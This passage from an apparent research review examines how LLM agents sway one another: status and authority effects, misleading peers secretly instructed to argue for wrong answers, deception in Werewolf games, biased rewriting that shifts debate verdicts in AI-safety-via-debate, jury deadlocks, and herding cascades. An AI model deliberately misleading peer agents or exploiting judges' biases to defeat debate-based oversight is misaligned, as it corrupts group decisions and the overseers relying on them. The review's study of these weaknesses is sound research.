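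An agent's title also had no influence unless the agent took a clear position. GPT-4o's authoritative agents scored the two texts equally in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the role and test set. In those cases, General Public's agreement with them fell by 31 to 36 points by the fourth message. When they preferred one text, agreement rose by 29 to 36 points.

Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, gave both agents roles in a hierarchy, using 14 pairs such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef. One agent tried to persuade the other, starting from arguments in an existing collection of dialogues, and GPT-5 judged whether it had succeeded.

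| Model | Low-status persuader | High-status persuader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 5.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 6.1 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 18.3% | 24.7% | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 3.7 |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 2.5 |

High status helped persuaders in every model, though less in the larger ones. The effect shrank slowly as conversations went on, and for Qwen it fell from 5.9 points after five turns to 5.1 after fifteen. Even high-status persuaders failed at least about 70% of the time.

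These figures reflect both the persuader's rank and differences in how the persuader writes. In the same study's collaborative conversations, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 used "we" more and "I" less when they played the senior role, as human leaders do. A model playing a teacher may also write what a teacher would say to a principal. GPT-5 judges only the text, so it can't distinguish a changed opinion from a polite concession.

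### A more capable author

In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) varied the number and ability of misleading peers and the length and style of their arguments, all in one design. A representative agent reads an answer and a short argument from each of five peers, then makes the final decision. The misleading peers have secret instructions to argue for one particular wrong option, while the honest ones try to answer correctly. The peers never respond to the representative.

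The first test varied only the number of misleading peers, and every agent ran on the same model. The table gives the representative's accuracy, averaged across subject groups, on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions with ten options each.

| Model | None misleading | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | All 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.1% | 36.4% | 29.9% | 22.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46.6% | 45.2% | 31.3% | 10.0% |
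| Gemma3-12B | 41.6% | 37.2% | 23.1% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.4% | 44.3% | 38.6% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.7% | 56.8% | 48.8% | 25.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 57.9% | 53.9% | 39.4% | 19.5% |

Two misleading peers lowered each model's accuracy by less than 5 points. Adding a third, which gives the wrong option a majority, lowered it by another 6 to 15 points. Gemma's accuracy of 0.5% is far below the 10% it would get by guessing, so it must have adopted the peers' wrong answer almost every time.

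The representative is partly following instructions when it sides with the majority, though Ko and colleagues describe this as peer pressure overriding the agent's own reasoning. Under its prompt, it must choose "based on the responses generated by other agents" and not explain its choice. The losses are realistic for systems that use such a prompt, but they probably overstate how far an agent yields when it is free to rely on its own knowledge.

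A reasoning model, o4-mini, also became less accurate as the number of misleading peers grew. Ko and colleagues made it the representative and tested it on BBQ, a set of questions about social bias. On questions about race where the text contains the answer, its accuracy was 98.8% with two misleading peers, 88.4% with three and 71.7% with five. Where the text leaves the answer open, so that "unknown" is correct, its accuracy was 98.6% with two, 66.8% with three and 27.8% with five.

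To test the effect of the peers' ability, Ko and colleagues kept the number of misleading peers at three and changed the model that wrote their arguments. In MetaTool, the third test set, a model must decide whether a task needs an outside software tool and, if so, which one. The table gives the representative's accuracy in per cent.

| Representative | Misleading peers | BBQ | MMLU-Pro | Tool needed? | Which tool? |
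|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 75.0 | 29.9 | 46.4 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 22.6 | 28.0 | 61.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o | 67.0 | 25.2 | 32.8 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9 | 37.4 | 39.0 | 66.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.4 | 31.3 | 8.8 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4o | 72.4 | 35.1 | 8.8 | 56.1 |

The larger Qwen model did more damage as an opponent on every test. GPT-4o is even more capable, but it did less damage than Qwen2.5-14B on the exam questions. Ko and colleagues suggest that arguments persuade the representative more when they come from its own model family.

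They call the effect of ability "perceived expertise". But the prompt never identifies the stronger peers, so the representative can judge them only by what they write. A better argument for a wrong answer looks like better evidence, and an agent that accepts it may be weighing the argument rather than deferring to the speaker. Attaching the stronger model's arguments to the weaker model's name, and vice versa, would distinguish between these explanations.

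Ko and colleagues also present a case in which one Qwen2.5-14B peer persuaded a Qwen2.5-7B representative against four correct peers. They take it as confirmation that ability can outweigh a majority, which can happen but is not typical. Making the single misleading peer the larger model instead of a copy of the representative lowered average accuracy by only 1.6 points on BBQ and 1.2 on MMLU-Pro, but by 6.1 on choosing a tool.

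### Greater length

In the test of length, one misleading peer wrote between one sentence and three paragraphs, while the four honest peers wrote one sentence each. All agents ran on the same Qwen model.

Longer misleading arguments lowered accuracy most clearly on BBQ questions where the text contains the answer. As the argument grew from about 55 words to about 250, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell from 81.4% to 71.9% on questions about gender and from 91.4% to 81.2% on questions about race. Length made almost no difference to this model when the correct answer was "unknown". Qwen2.5-7B lost roughly 3 to 4 percentage points on both kinds of question.

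Argument length had little effect on exam questions. Average accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 1.9 points lower with the longest arguments than with the shortest for Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.7 points lower for Qwen2.5-14B. On the gender questions where length hurt Qwen2.5-14B most, a second misleading peer with a one-sentence argument lowered accuracy to 65.1%, compared with 71.9% for a single peer with three paragraphs. These results suggest that one long argument is less disruptive than an additional opponent, although Ko and colleagues write that it can be as disruptive.

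A longer argument usually contains more reasons. To test the effect of length alone, an experimenter would have to pad a short argument without adding a reason, and check that the padding doesn't make it sound more certain.

### Appeals to credibility, logic and emotion

Ko and colleagues then told three misleading peers to stress their experience and reliability, to give structured logic and evidence, or to appeal to emotion. None of these styles reliably made the peers better at misleading Qwen2.5-7B, and its accuracy rose slightly on some BBQ questions. Appeals to credibility and logic lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy in every group of exam subjects. All three styles lowered its accuracy by up to 7 points on BBQ questions that gave too little information to answer, but none lowered it when the text contained the answer.

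Ko and colleagues infer that more capable models are more sensitive to persuasion, but two sizes of one model are weak evidence for that. The comparison condition was also not fully neutral, despite its name, because the basic instructions already told misleading peers to be persuasive and allowed fictional sources or fake authority. The experiment therefore measures the effect of an extra request for credibility when the arguments may already include appeals to it, so it may understate the effect of the style.

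### A confident tone

In the party game Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves and the rest must find them through discussion. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, used it to compare cautious statements with firm ones. They had language models play 200 seven-player games and collected 1,224 messages in which one player cast suspicion on another. They then gave each game's history to 40 configurations of open models, with 1 to 120 billion parameters, each acting as a player on the villagers' side. Each model rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a werewolf), read the message, and reported how far its opinion of each had shifted, also from −3 to +3.

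A direct accusation raised suspicion of the accused about twice as much as a soft one. The average shifts were 0.98 for direct and 0.49 for soft accusations when the accuser was a villager, and 0.74 and 0.30 when the accuser was a werewolf. Accusing someone also made the accuser look more innocent, by 0.34 to 0.57 points on average.

A larger shift after a firmer statement can be reasonable, because "she is a werewolf" expresses more certainty than "she might be". The firm and tentative messages also came from different moments in the games, so the players may have had better grounds for the firm ones.

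The next table shows how far suspicion of the accused rose, depending on what the model had thought of the accuser beforehand.

| Earlier opinion of the accuser | Accuser is a villager | Accuser is a werewolf |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Neutral | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Distrusted | 0.33 | 0.14 |

Models believed a trusted accuser about equally whether or not the accuser was honest. They couldn't see anyone's true role, so the near-equal figures mean that they found nothing in a trusted werewolf's message to give it away. They failed to detect deception, but they didn't necessarily trust too much, since a reasonable player who had wrongly come to trust a werewolf might do no better.

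The responses to distrusted accusers are more informative. Werewolves have a motive to accuse villagers, so an accusation from a likely werewolf is some evidence that the accused is innocent. Models with up to 4 billion parameters still became more suspicious of the accused (0.30) and less suspicious of the accuser (−0.56). Models with at least 30 billion shifted in the right direction, becoming slightly less suspicious of the accused (−0.12) and more suspicious of the accuser (0.47). Each model saw its own earlier rating when it reported a shift, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this may have anchored its answer. They tested no closed models.

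Changes in wording that leave the stated certainty the same seem to matter much less. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewrote one player's messages in Werewolf to use simpler or richer vocabulary, or to be more or less polite. They excluded hedged phrasing because it would have changed how strongly the speaker committed to a claim. They replayed each day of 30 games from a saved point, making 4,335 replays with one DeepSeek model.

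Neither change affected how much the other players trusted the speaker. For vocabulary, the estimated effects were within 0.03 points of zero on a ten-point scale. Simpler and richer vocabulary each raised the share of votes that changed by about 4 percentage points compared with a plain paraphrase, but neither increase was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Even replaying a day without any rewriting changed 14% to 16% of votes.

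Other models may react differently. Li and colleagues cite work by Maraia and colleagues in which some models more readily accepted false claims written in a formal, sophisticated style. They also cite work by Hwang and colleagues in which models acting as judges gave wrong mathematical solutions higher scores when the solutions came with persuasive appeals.

### Biased arguments in front of a judge

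A judge who must choose between two debaters hears an answer to each argument, which might limit the influence of style. Some researchers propose debate as a way to supervise AI systems, on the theory that true claims are easier to defend than false ones. In October 2026, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with four detective stories. In each debate, one model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The experimenters rewrote one side's arguments in one of four ways:

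- **Anchoring:** the debater keeps returning to one early point as the standard for judging everything else.
- **Jargon:** the debater describes ordinary facts in legal or technical language.
- **Verbosity:** the debater gives a longer argument with an additional reason.
- **Fallacy:** the debater uses faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.

The main result is that the rewriting shifted the verdicts of 369 human judges towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. The estimates for the four methods ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but the study was too small to establish an effect for any one of them. Judges who correctly identified the rewritten side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges.

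Liu and colleagues also had six language models judge the debates, but only to filter them. They kept a rewritten debate if at least one model switched to the rewritten side and none switched away from it, and otherwise generated a new version. All 64 remaining debates therefore shifted at least one model in the expected direction, so the results can't show how often such rewriting works on models.

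The results suggest that models differ. For each model, the rewriting favoured the side it had rejected in the original version in 32 of the 64 debates. GPT-5.4 switched in 23 of its 32, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4. Each model judged each debate once, so some switches may be due to chance, and the filter could exaggerate the difference by tending to keep debates that sway the more changeable models.

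### When deference is reasonable

An agent that ignored expertise would also make avoidable mistakes. Suppose it is 90% sure of its answer to a question with two options, and a specialist who is right 95% of the time disagrees. The disagreement multiplies the odds against the agent's answer by 19, which leaves it with a 32% chance of being correct, so the agent should switch. If the peer who disagrees is right only 80% of the time, the agent's answer still has a 69% chance of being correct, and the agent should keep it.

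Bajaj and Tiganj's results allow a rough estimate of how often experts must be right for deference to improve their models' accuracy. On reading comprehension, the models were right about 89% of the time alone and 63.5% of the time when nine experts were wrong. Wrong experts therefore lowered accuracy by about 25 points, while correct experts could raise it by at most 11, by removing every remaining error. Even in that best case, deference would improve accuracy overall only if the experts' shared answer was right more than about 69% of the time. Panels of real experts could well be right that often, but ordinary models that a prompt calls experts might not be.

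A label that is right half the time by design can't show whether a model trusts good sources more than bad ones. Bajaj and Tiganj accept this and describe their experiment as a test of sensitivity to framing. A test of reasonable deference has to vary the source's accuracy and let the model learn it, for example by revealing the correct answers to earlier questions. It also has to count the errors that the source corrects. An agent that defers sensibly would follow an accurate source without a title over an inaccurate one with a title, and would give a physician's view little extra weight on a question about contract law.

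A good source should change more of an agent's answers where the agent is unsure. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* measured how often models yielded to a user at different levels of uncertainty. In GPT-5.4, greater user expertise only strengthened the link between uncertainty and yielding, which is roughly what Bayes' rule predicts. In Mistral 3.2 24B and Qwen2.5 32B, greater expertise instead raised the baseline rate of yielding, including on questions where the model had little reason to doubt its answer.

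## Experiments with live discussion: first speakers, opening votes and verdicts

Agents in a live discussion can influence each other because, unlike scripted peers, each one replies to what the others have just written. An agent's opening remark can change a peer's answer, and that new answer can then change the agent's own. Studying speaking order, lone dissenters and the pooling of facts requires this kind of experiment.

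Live discussion gives the experimenter less control. If two agents start far apart and end in agreement, one may have persuaded the other, or both may have drifted towards the opinion that their shared model gives without discussion. Fixing one agent's messages would turn that agent back into a script, so experimenters usually rerun the whole discussion with one feature changed, such as who speaks first. A discussion among twelve agents also counts as one observation, since what each agent says depends on the others.

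### Who speaks first

*Beyond Inefficiency* (Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold, 2026), a study of rudeness, provides the clearest measurement of a first-speaker effect. Pairs of agents debated 64 topics, such as whether to ban gambling. One agent argued for the motion and the other against it, each instructed to convince the other, and they debated until they agreed. The agent that spoke first won more often than chance in all three models.

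| Model | Debates | Opener wins when arguing for | Opener wins when arguing against | Gain for the "for" side from opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 691 | 68.7% | 67.7% | 36 points |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3,986 | 66.3% | 66.4% | 33 points |
| Mistral Small 24B | 4,000 | 57.8% | 62.3% | 20 points |

The last column compares debates in which the "for" side spoke first with those in which it spoke second, and assumes that every debate had a winner. With the two larger models, speaking first helped at least as much as being rude. A rude agent won 60% to 64% of the time with those models, but about 75% of the time with Mistral.

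Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold suggest two causes, anchoring on the first argument and a learned tendency to agree, but they did not test either. Turn-taking could also produce part of the effect, because if a debate ends when one agent gives in, the second speaker gets the first chance to give in. If both agents have a 15% chance of giving in each time they reply, the opener wins with probability 1/(2 − 0.15), or 54%, even though the order of the arguments has not changed either agent's opinion. Such debates would last 7.7 arguments on average, as GPT-OSS's civil debates did. The real debates varied much less in length than they would under this assumption, which makes the opener's advantage from turn-taking larger. If both agents always gave in at their fourth reply, for example, the opener would win every time. Measuring both agents' opinions after an equal number of turns would separate persuasion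 from turn-taking.

Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, measured opinions in this way. Two agents discussed one of twelve statements, such as "Climate change is an important issue to address", for five rounds. Each began with an assigned opinion between −2 (strongly disagree) and +2 (strongly agree). After every round the experimenters asked both agents for their opinions, without leaving the question in the conversation. They then fitted a formula to the changes. Leaving out the factors that make each influence fade over the rounds, agent $i$'s expected change after hearing agent $j$ is

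$$\alpha\,(x_j - x_i) + \beta_{\text{topic}}\,(b - x_i) + \beta_{\text{agree}}\,(2 - x_i) + \beta_{\text{anchor}}\,(x_{\text{first}} - x_i)$$

The four terms stand for different pulls:

- **Interaction:** the other agent's current opinion, $x_j$.
- **Topic bias:** the model's own default opinion on the subject, $b$.
- **Agreement bias:** the answer "strongly agree", whichever way the statement is worded.
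- **Anchoring:** the first speaker's opening opinion, $x_{\text{first}}$. This term applies only to the second speaker.

For the second speaker in the first round, the other agent's current opinion is the first speaker's opening opinion. The anchoring term therefore measures how much further the second speaker moves than the first. It was negative in five of the six models, so the second speaker moved less, which is the opposite of a first-speaker effect. However, the term on its own predicted very little of the change.

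The two studies have no model in common, and they measure different things. An agent can concede a debate after its opinion shifts only slightly, or shift a long way without conceding. Together, the studies give good evidence that the opener tends to win a debate, but little evidence that the opener's view has extra influence on the other agent's opinion.

In all six models, topic bias explained more of the change in opinion than any other single term. Agents that started as climate sceptics moved towards the scientific consensus, mostly after a single exchange. An observer who saw only the transcript might attribute this shift to the peer's arguments rather than to topic bias. Agreement bias was strong in Llama-3.1-8B and negative in Qwen2.5-7B. A group of Llama agents could therefore end up favouring a statement or its negation, depending on which one the organiser put to them. GPT-4o-mini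 and Grok 4.1 Fast changed their opinions least, and Grok's agents finished about as far apart as they had started.

The effect of speaking order is hard to isolate in richer settings. In an early study of leadership, *Helmsman of the Masses?*, Du and Zhang (2024) added an elected sheriff to seven-player games of Werewolf. The sheriff decides which neighbour speaks first, then sums up the discussion and recommends a vote. Du and Zhang measured how far the other players trusted the sheriff and how often they changed their votes after the summary, and concluded that few models could lead opinion. But any influence the sheriff has could come from the role itself, from having been elected or from speaking last, so the game can't show what effect speaking first would have.

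### Twelve jurors and an opening vote

In the 1957 film *12 Angry Men*, eleven of twelve jurors begin by voting to convict a young man of murdering his father, and the twelfth persuades them all to acquit. *12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) staged the same case with twelve agents. Each agent received the case file, one of the film's characters to play and that character's opening vote. Another language model chose who would speak next. The jurors voted every twelve turns, and a verdict had to be unanimous. If three votes in a row brought no change, the run ended as a hung jury.

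Ersoz ran this version three times with GPT-4o and three times with Llama-4-Scout, an open model from Meta. Ersoz then ran two variations, one without the opening votes and one with instructions for jurors to weigh all the evidence fairly and update their position if a counter-argument was sound.

| Condition | GPT-4o: vote changes per run | Llama-4-Scout: vote changes per run | Verdicts in six runs |
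|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned opening votes | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| No opening votes | 0.7 | 3.3 | 1 |
| Told to stay open-minded | 1.0 | 6.0 | 0 |

Seventeen of the 18 runs ended without a verdict. In the other, a Llama jury without assigned votes acquitted after 64 turns and six changes of vote. For six changes to make the vote unanimous, at least six jurors must have favoured acquittal at the first count, so this jury didn't repeat the film's reversal of a large majority.

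The jurors cited at least six of the eight pieces of evidence in every run, but the number they cited did not predict changes of vote. Some Llama agents wrongly declared the jury unanimous and wrote "THE END". Ersoz calls the main result anchoring, but here the term refers to jurors keeping their opening positions.

Ersoz attributes the difference between the models to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model towards answers that people rate highly. In Ersoz's view, GPT-4o has had more RLHF and has learned that dropping a position is bad behaviour, while Llama-4-Scout has had less and stays flexible. The evidence for this is thin, because it comes from two older models from different companies, with three runs per condition, and OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's full training procedure. Ersoz acknowledges these limits. A proper test would compare versions of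 one model with more and less RLHF.

Other experiments also count against the explanation. GPT-4o often changed its answers after seeing its peers' answers in studies by Weng and colleagues and by Hao and colleagues, so its training did not make it rigid in general. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold suggest that RLHF makes agents agree too soon. If RLHF can lead to both early agreement and refusal to agree, predicting either one requires knowing what other conditions lead to it.

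The assigned characters are a simpler explanation for much of the deadlock. To convict, the jury needed only Juror 8 to change his vote, but his description calls him "unshakeable in his commitment to justice". To acquit, it needed eleven jurors to change theirs, including Juror 3, who is described as "absolutely certain the boy is guilty". An agent that plays either man well won't change its vote. Leaving out the opening vote may not help much if the rest of the description still implies one. The characters alone don't explain why Llama responded to the open-minded instruction and GPT-4o did not, but GPT-4o may have followed the descriptions more strictly.

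The jury experiment also had no human comparison group, so it is unknown whether twelve real people with the same instructions would have reached a verdict. Ersoz compares the jury with a screenplay whose writer decided who would change his mind and when.

### Majorities, with and without a right answer

Agents without an assigned side should be easier to sway. In *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran 2,600 debates on five disputed policies, such as universal basic income and the death penalty. Debaters argued for and against each policy over three turns. After each turn, a neutral agent, always GPT-4o, picked the most persuasive debater. The study counts a pick as conformity when the chosen debater is on the larger side or the side with the more capable model.

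This measure is flawed because even a neutral agent that picks a debater at random will favour the larger side. If two debaters argue for a policy and one against, it will do so two-thirds of the time. The next table averages the reported rates from debates where supporters had the advantage and debates where opponents did, and adds the rate for random picks.

| Debaters | Side counted | Neutral agent's picks | Random picks |
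|---|---|---|---|
| Two against one, equal models | Larger side | 63.5% | 66.7% |
| One against one, unequal models | Stronger model | 67.3% | 50% |
| One stronger against two weaker | Stronger model | 62.1% | 33.3% |
| Two stronger against one weaker | Stronger models | 78.8% | 66.7% |

Choi and colleagues conclude that neutral agents conform to the majority. The first row doesn't support this, because the larger side won slightly less often than it would have with random picks. When they reworded the topics to favour the opposite side, the larger side won 70.8% of the picks, slightly more than random. Its success could be due solely to a bigger team having more chances to produce the best argument.

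Stronger models do have an advantage, but its size varies. In one-against-one debates, Qwen2.5-7B won 83% of the picks against the very small Qwen2.5-3B, but the stronger model won only 57% to 63% in the other three pairings. The neutral agent also leaned to one side. Before any debate, GPT-4o favoured basic income in 65% of trials and opposed it in 1%. Choi and colleagues allowed for this by giving each side the advantage in turn.

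Questions with a provable answer allow a better test of a majority's influence. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, used puzzles in which the solver must work out from characters' statements which of them always tell the truth, which always lie, and which may do either. The agents, usually in groups of three, first answered separately. They then discussed one character at a time, and each could revise its answer before the group moved on.

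Accuracy rose greatly after discussion. On puzzles with four characters, the group's vote solved 17.3% before the debate and 69.3% after it, while individual agents' accuracy rose from 35.3% to 77.1%. With eight characters, individual accuracy rose from 22.7% to 44.9%. The agents might have made some of these gains without discussion. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, reworking the puzzle alone, one character at a time, helped as much as reading peers' arguments.

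Agents that began a round in a correct majority ended it with the right answer more than 97% of the time with every model. Agents that began in a wrong majority switched to the right answer in 34.4% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0% with GPT-5 mini and 3.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in one of the mixed teams.

Wu and colleagues attribute the low escape rates to majority pressure. But an agent in a wrong majority has also given the wrong answer, so it may be sticking to its own opening answer. Agents in a minority help to separate the two explanations, because persistence would keep them at their opening answer while conformity would move them to the majority's. These agents kept a correct answer more readily than they corrected a wrong one, which Wu and colleagues read as a bias towards the opening answer. A correct answer is also easier to defend in a logic puzzle, so this evidence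 for persistence is suggestive at best.

Groups in which no answer had a majority at the start ended up more accurate than groups with similar initial accuracy that did have one, though their agents agreed less along the way. The study also varied "debate order", the order in which agents discussed the characters, which does not measure the effect of speaking first.

### Facts that only one agent holds

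In all these debates, agents could in principle reach the right answer alone. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus devised a task, called a hidden profile, that no group member can solve alone. The facts that everyone has favour a wrong option, and the facts that rule it out are scattered among the members.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example. Four village leaders must choose where to evacuate. All of them know that West City lies across a bridge and has well-stocked hotels, that East Town lies through a tunnel and offers shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each leader also knows one more fact:

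- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire has blocked the supply truck.

North Hill looks worst on the shared facts. But the river and the dam together rule out the bridge, and the truck and the fire together rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which still has a driveway. None of the leaders can work this out from their own fact, and none knows that the others hold different facts.

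A group can fail at this without any pressure to conform. Suppose each leader has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know. At least one of the four will mention a shared fact 76% of the time, but a private fact will come up only 30% of the time. All four private facts will come up in 0.8% of discussions.

Li and colleagues compiled 65 such tasks into a test set called HiddenBench and tested 15 models on it. Single agents with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time, while agents that each held only some of the facts chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67.1%, and GPT-5 nano did not improve with discussion. Models that reasoned well alone did not reliably do well in groups. Li and colleagues generated 57 of the tasks automatically and kept only those that GPT-4.1 nearly always solved with all the facts and rarely solved without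 them, so GPT-4.1's low accuracy before discussion is partly a result of how the tasks were selected.

They also compared GPT-4.1 with 24 groups of four people on three of the tasks. The people chatted for up to 15 minutes and earned money for correct answers.

| | Partial facts, before discussion | Partial facts, after discussion | All facts, no discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
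| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 did better than people when it had all the facts and worse when it had to get them from others. Discussion closed about 54% of the gap between partial and full information for people and 31% for GPT-4.1. The model's 31% came from 15-round discussions, the best of the four lengths tested; at the other lengths it closed 10.8% to 20.0%. The comparison shows that discussion doesn't fully make up for partial information in human groups either, but it is small and covers one model from 2025, so it doesn't show that people outperform agents in general.

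To find the cause of the low accuracy, Li and colleagues made every agent disclose all its facts in the first round of 18 tasks. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents had failed to share what they knew and to ask what others knew. Stubbornness was not the cause, because they dropped their opening choices almost every time once all the facts were shared. An agent in a weak group might simply say "I agree—let's choose East Town", whereas one running on Gemini 2.5 Pro remarked that a peer's point about the dam was new to it.

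The prompt may have made this worse by telling agents to keep each reply to one or two sentences, though fifteen rounds still left ample room for a handful of facts. Larger groups did worse, as the calculation about mentioning facts would suggest. Discussion added 34.8 points with three agents and 0.6 with seven. However, groups of different sizes faced different tasks, and there were only five tasks for groups of seven.

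Agents can also misjudge what their peers privately think. In *Phantom Consensus*, Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) gave 480 workplace decisions to groups of four agents, who had to choose whether to proceed, block or ask for further review. Every agent had all the facts and first decided alone. Each then read comments that hinted at a wrong choice without stating any votes, decided again, and guessed what the others had privately decided. The comments were scripted, so this was not a live discussion, but they misrepresented private decisions that the agents had actually made.

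Accuracy fell in all nine models. It dropped from 77.6% to 61.2% in Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 77.0% to 29.2% in Qwen2.5-7B. In 9.8% to 47.3% of scenarios, depending on the model, at least three of the four agents answered correctly alone, but no more than one did after the comments. Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.8% when the comments contained no hint, so the hint caused most of its drop. Llama-3.1-8B lost as much accuracy from neutral comments as from slanted ones.

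The agents' guesses about their peers' private majority were wrong 56% to 77% of the time. The experimenters had supplied misleading comments, so a careful reader who took them as sincere would also have guessed wrong. The errors are therefore weak evidence of poor social judgment. Sheshanarayana and colleagues accept that they can't tell from their totals whether the wrong guesses caused the wrong decisions. When they revealed the real private decisions, Qwen2.5-7B returned to 77.1%. This may have worked because three mostly correct votes are good evidence about the answer, whatever the agent had believed about its peers. The study reports no comparison with human groups.

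### Why some groups freeze and others converge

An assigned role keeps an agent from changing its position only if the role includes that position, as when a character is certain of the defendant's guilt. A cultural background leaves most questions open. In *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) found that agents with assigned cultural identities conformed to their peers in simulated debates and had trouble keeping their identities and opinions consistent. An agent can abandon even a firm stance when its goal is to reach agreement. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold's debaters had opposite sides to defend, and one of them usually gave in within about ten arguments when both were civil.

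When evidence is private, a group can look both rigid and conformist. If all four village leaders start out in favour of East Town and stay there, a count of flips would show persistence and a measure of agreement would show consensus, but neither would show that the group lacked the facts to do better. Ersoz's jury may have had a similar problem. Some of the points that lead to acquittal in the film come from single characters, such as Juror 9, who notices that a witness had marks on her nose from glasses. If the agent playing him never raised this, the others had less reason to change their votes.

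When an answer can be checked, an agent has a reason to change its mind besides the number of peers who disagree. In the logic puzzles, one agent with a valid deduction could show the others their mistake, although weaker models often failed to recognise it. A question such as basic income has no such proof, and the model's default opinion can settle the outcome before anyone argues.

The voting rule determines how many jurors must change sides to reach a verdict. Suppose each of eleven jurors has an independent 80% chance of switching. All eleven will switch only 8.6% of the time, so a jury that needs unanimity will usually hang, but at least six will switch 98.8% of the time, which is enough for a majority to acquit. Majority rule can also hide how little a jury moved. Jurors in GPT-4o's three juries with assigned votes changed their votes three times in total, so no jury can have moved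 further than from 11–1 to 8–4, and all three would have convicted under majority rule.

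## Experiments with large populations: how early choices spread

An agent in a population of hundreds usually can't read everything the others have written. Instead, it sees something shorter, such as a vote count, a popularity ranking or one neighbour's latest message. An early choice can still influence everyone, because it changes what later agents see, and their choices then change what the next agents see.

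Experimenters can measure this by starting several identical populations and checking whether they reach the same outcome. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts did so with people in the Music Lab experiments, published in 2006. Participants could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. Some saw nothing about other people's choices. The rest were split among eight separate "worlds", where they saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Showing these counts made the songs' success more unequal and less predictable.

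### The Music Lab experiment with agents

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the experiment with 13 models. They generated 48 new songs, to reduce the risk that a model had met them in training, and used only the titles and lyrics. Each agent had an assigned age, gender, country and taste in music, and all the agents in a world ran on the same model. They took turns:

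1. The agent reads all 48 titles and picks four songs.
2. It reads the lyrics of those four and decides whether to recommend each one.
3. Each recommendation raises that song's count by one before the next agent's turn.

| Condition | Counts shown | Order of titles | Worlds per model | Agents per world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | No | Random | 1 | 1,440 |
| Weak influence | Yes | Random | 8 | 720 |
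| Strong influence | Yes | Most recommended first | 8 | 720 |

This makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in total. Every count starts at zero, so the second agent sees at most four songs with a recommendation. If it picks those songs to read, they can gain more recommendations. A song that nobody picks can't gain any, however good its lyrics. As in the cascade model, agents see earlier choices but not the reasons for them.

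### Divergence and unpredictability

A song's share is its percentage of all the recommendations in its world. Hashemi and colleagues treat its share in the independent world as its intrinsic appeal, meaning its appeal to that model's agents when they choose alone. They then measure how far each influence world departs from those shares, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

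Here $p_i$ is song $i$'s share in the influence world and $q_i$ is its share in the independent one. The divergence is zero if all the shares match. A song with a 5% share in the independent world and a 20% share in the influence world adds 0.20 × ln 4, or about 0.28. Songs with a smaller share in the influence world subtract from the total, but the total is never negative.

The second measure, unpredictability, compares the influence worlds with one another. For each song, it is the average gap in share between every pair of worlds, and the overall figure is the average over songs. A small example has three songs and three worlds:

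| Song | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Gaps between pairs of worlds | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 50% | 40, 10, 30 | 26.7 points |
| B | 30% | 70% | 30% | 40, 0, 40 | 26.7 points |
| C | 10% | 10% | 20% | 0, 10, 10 | 6.7 points |

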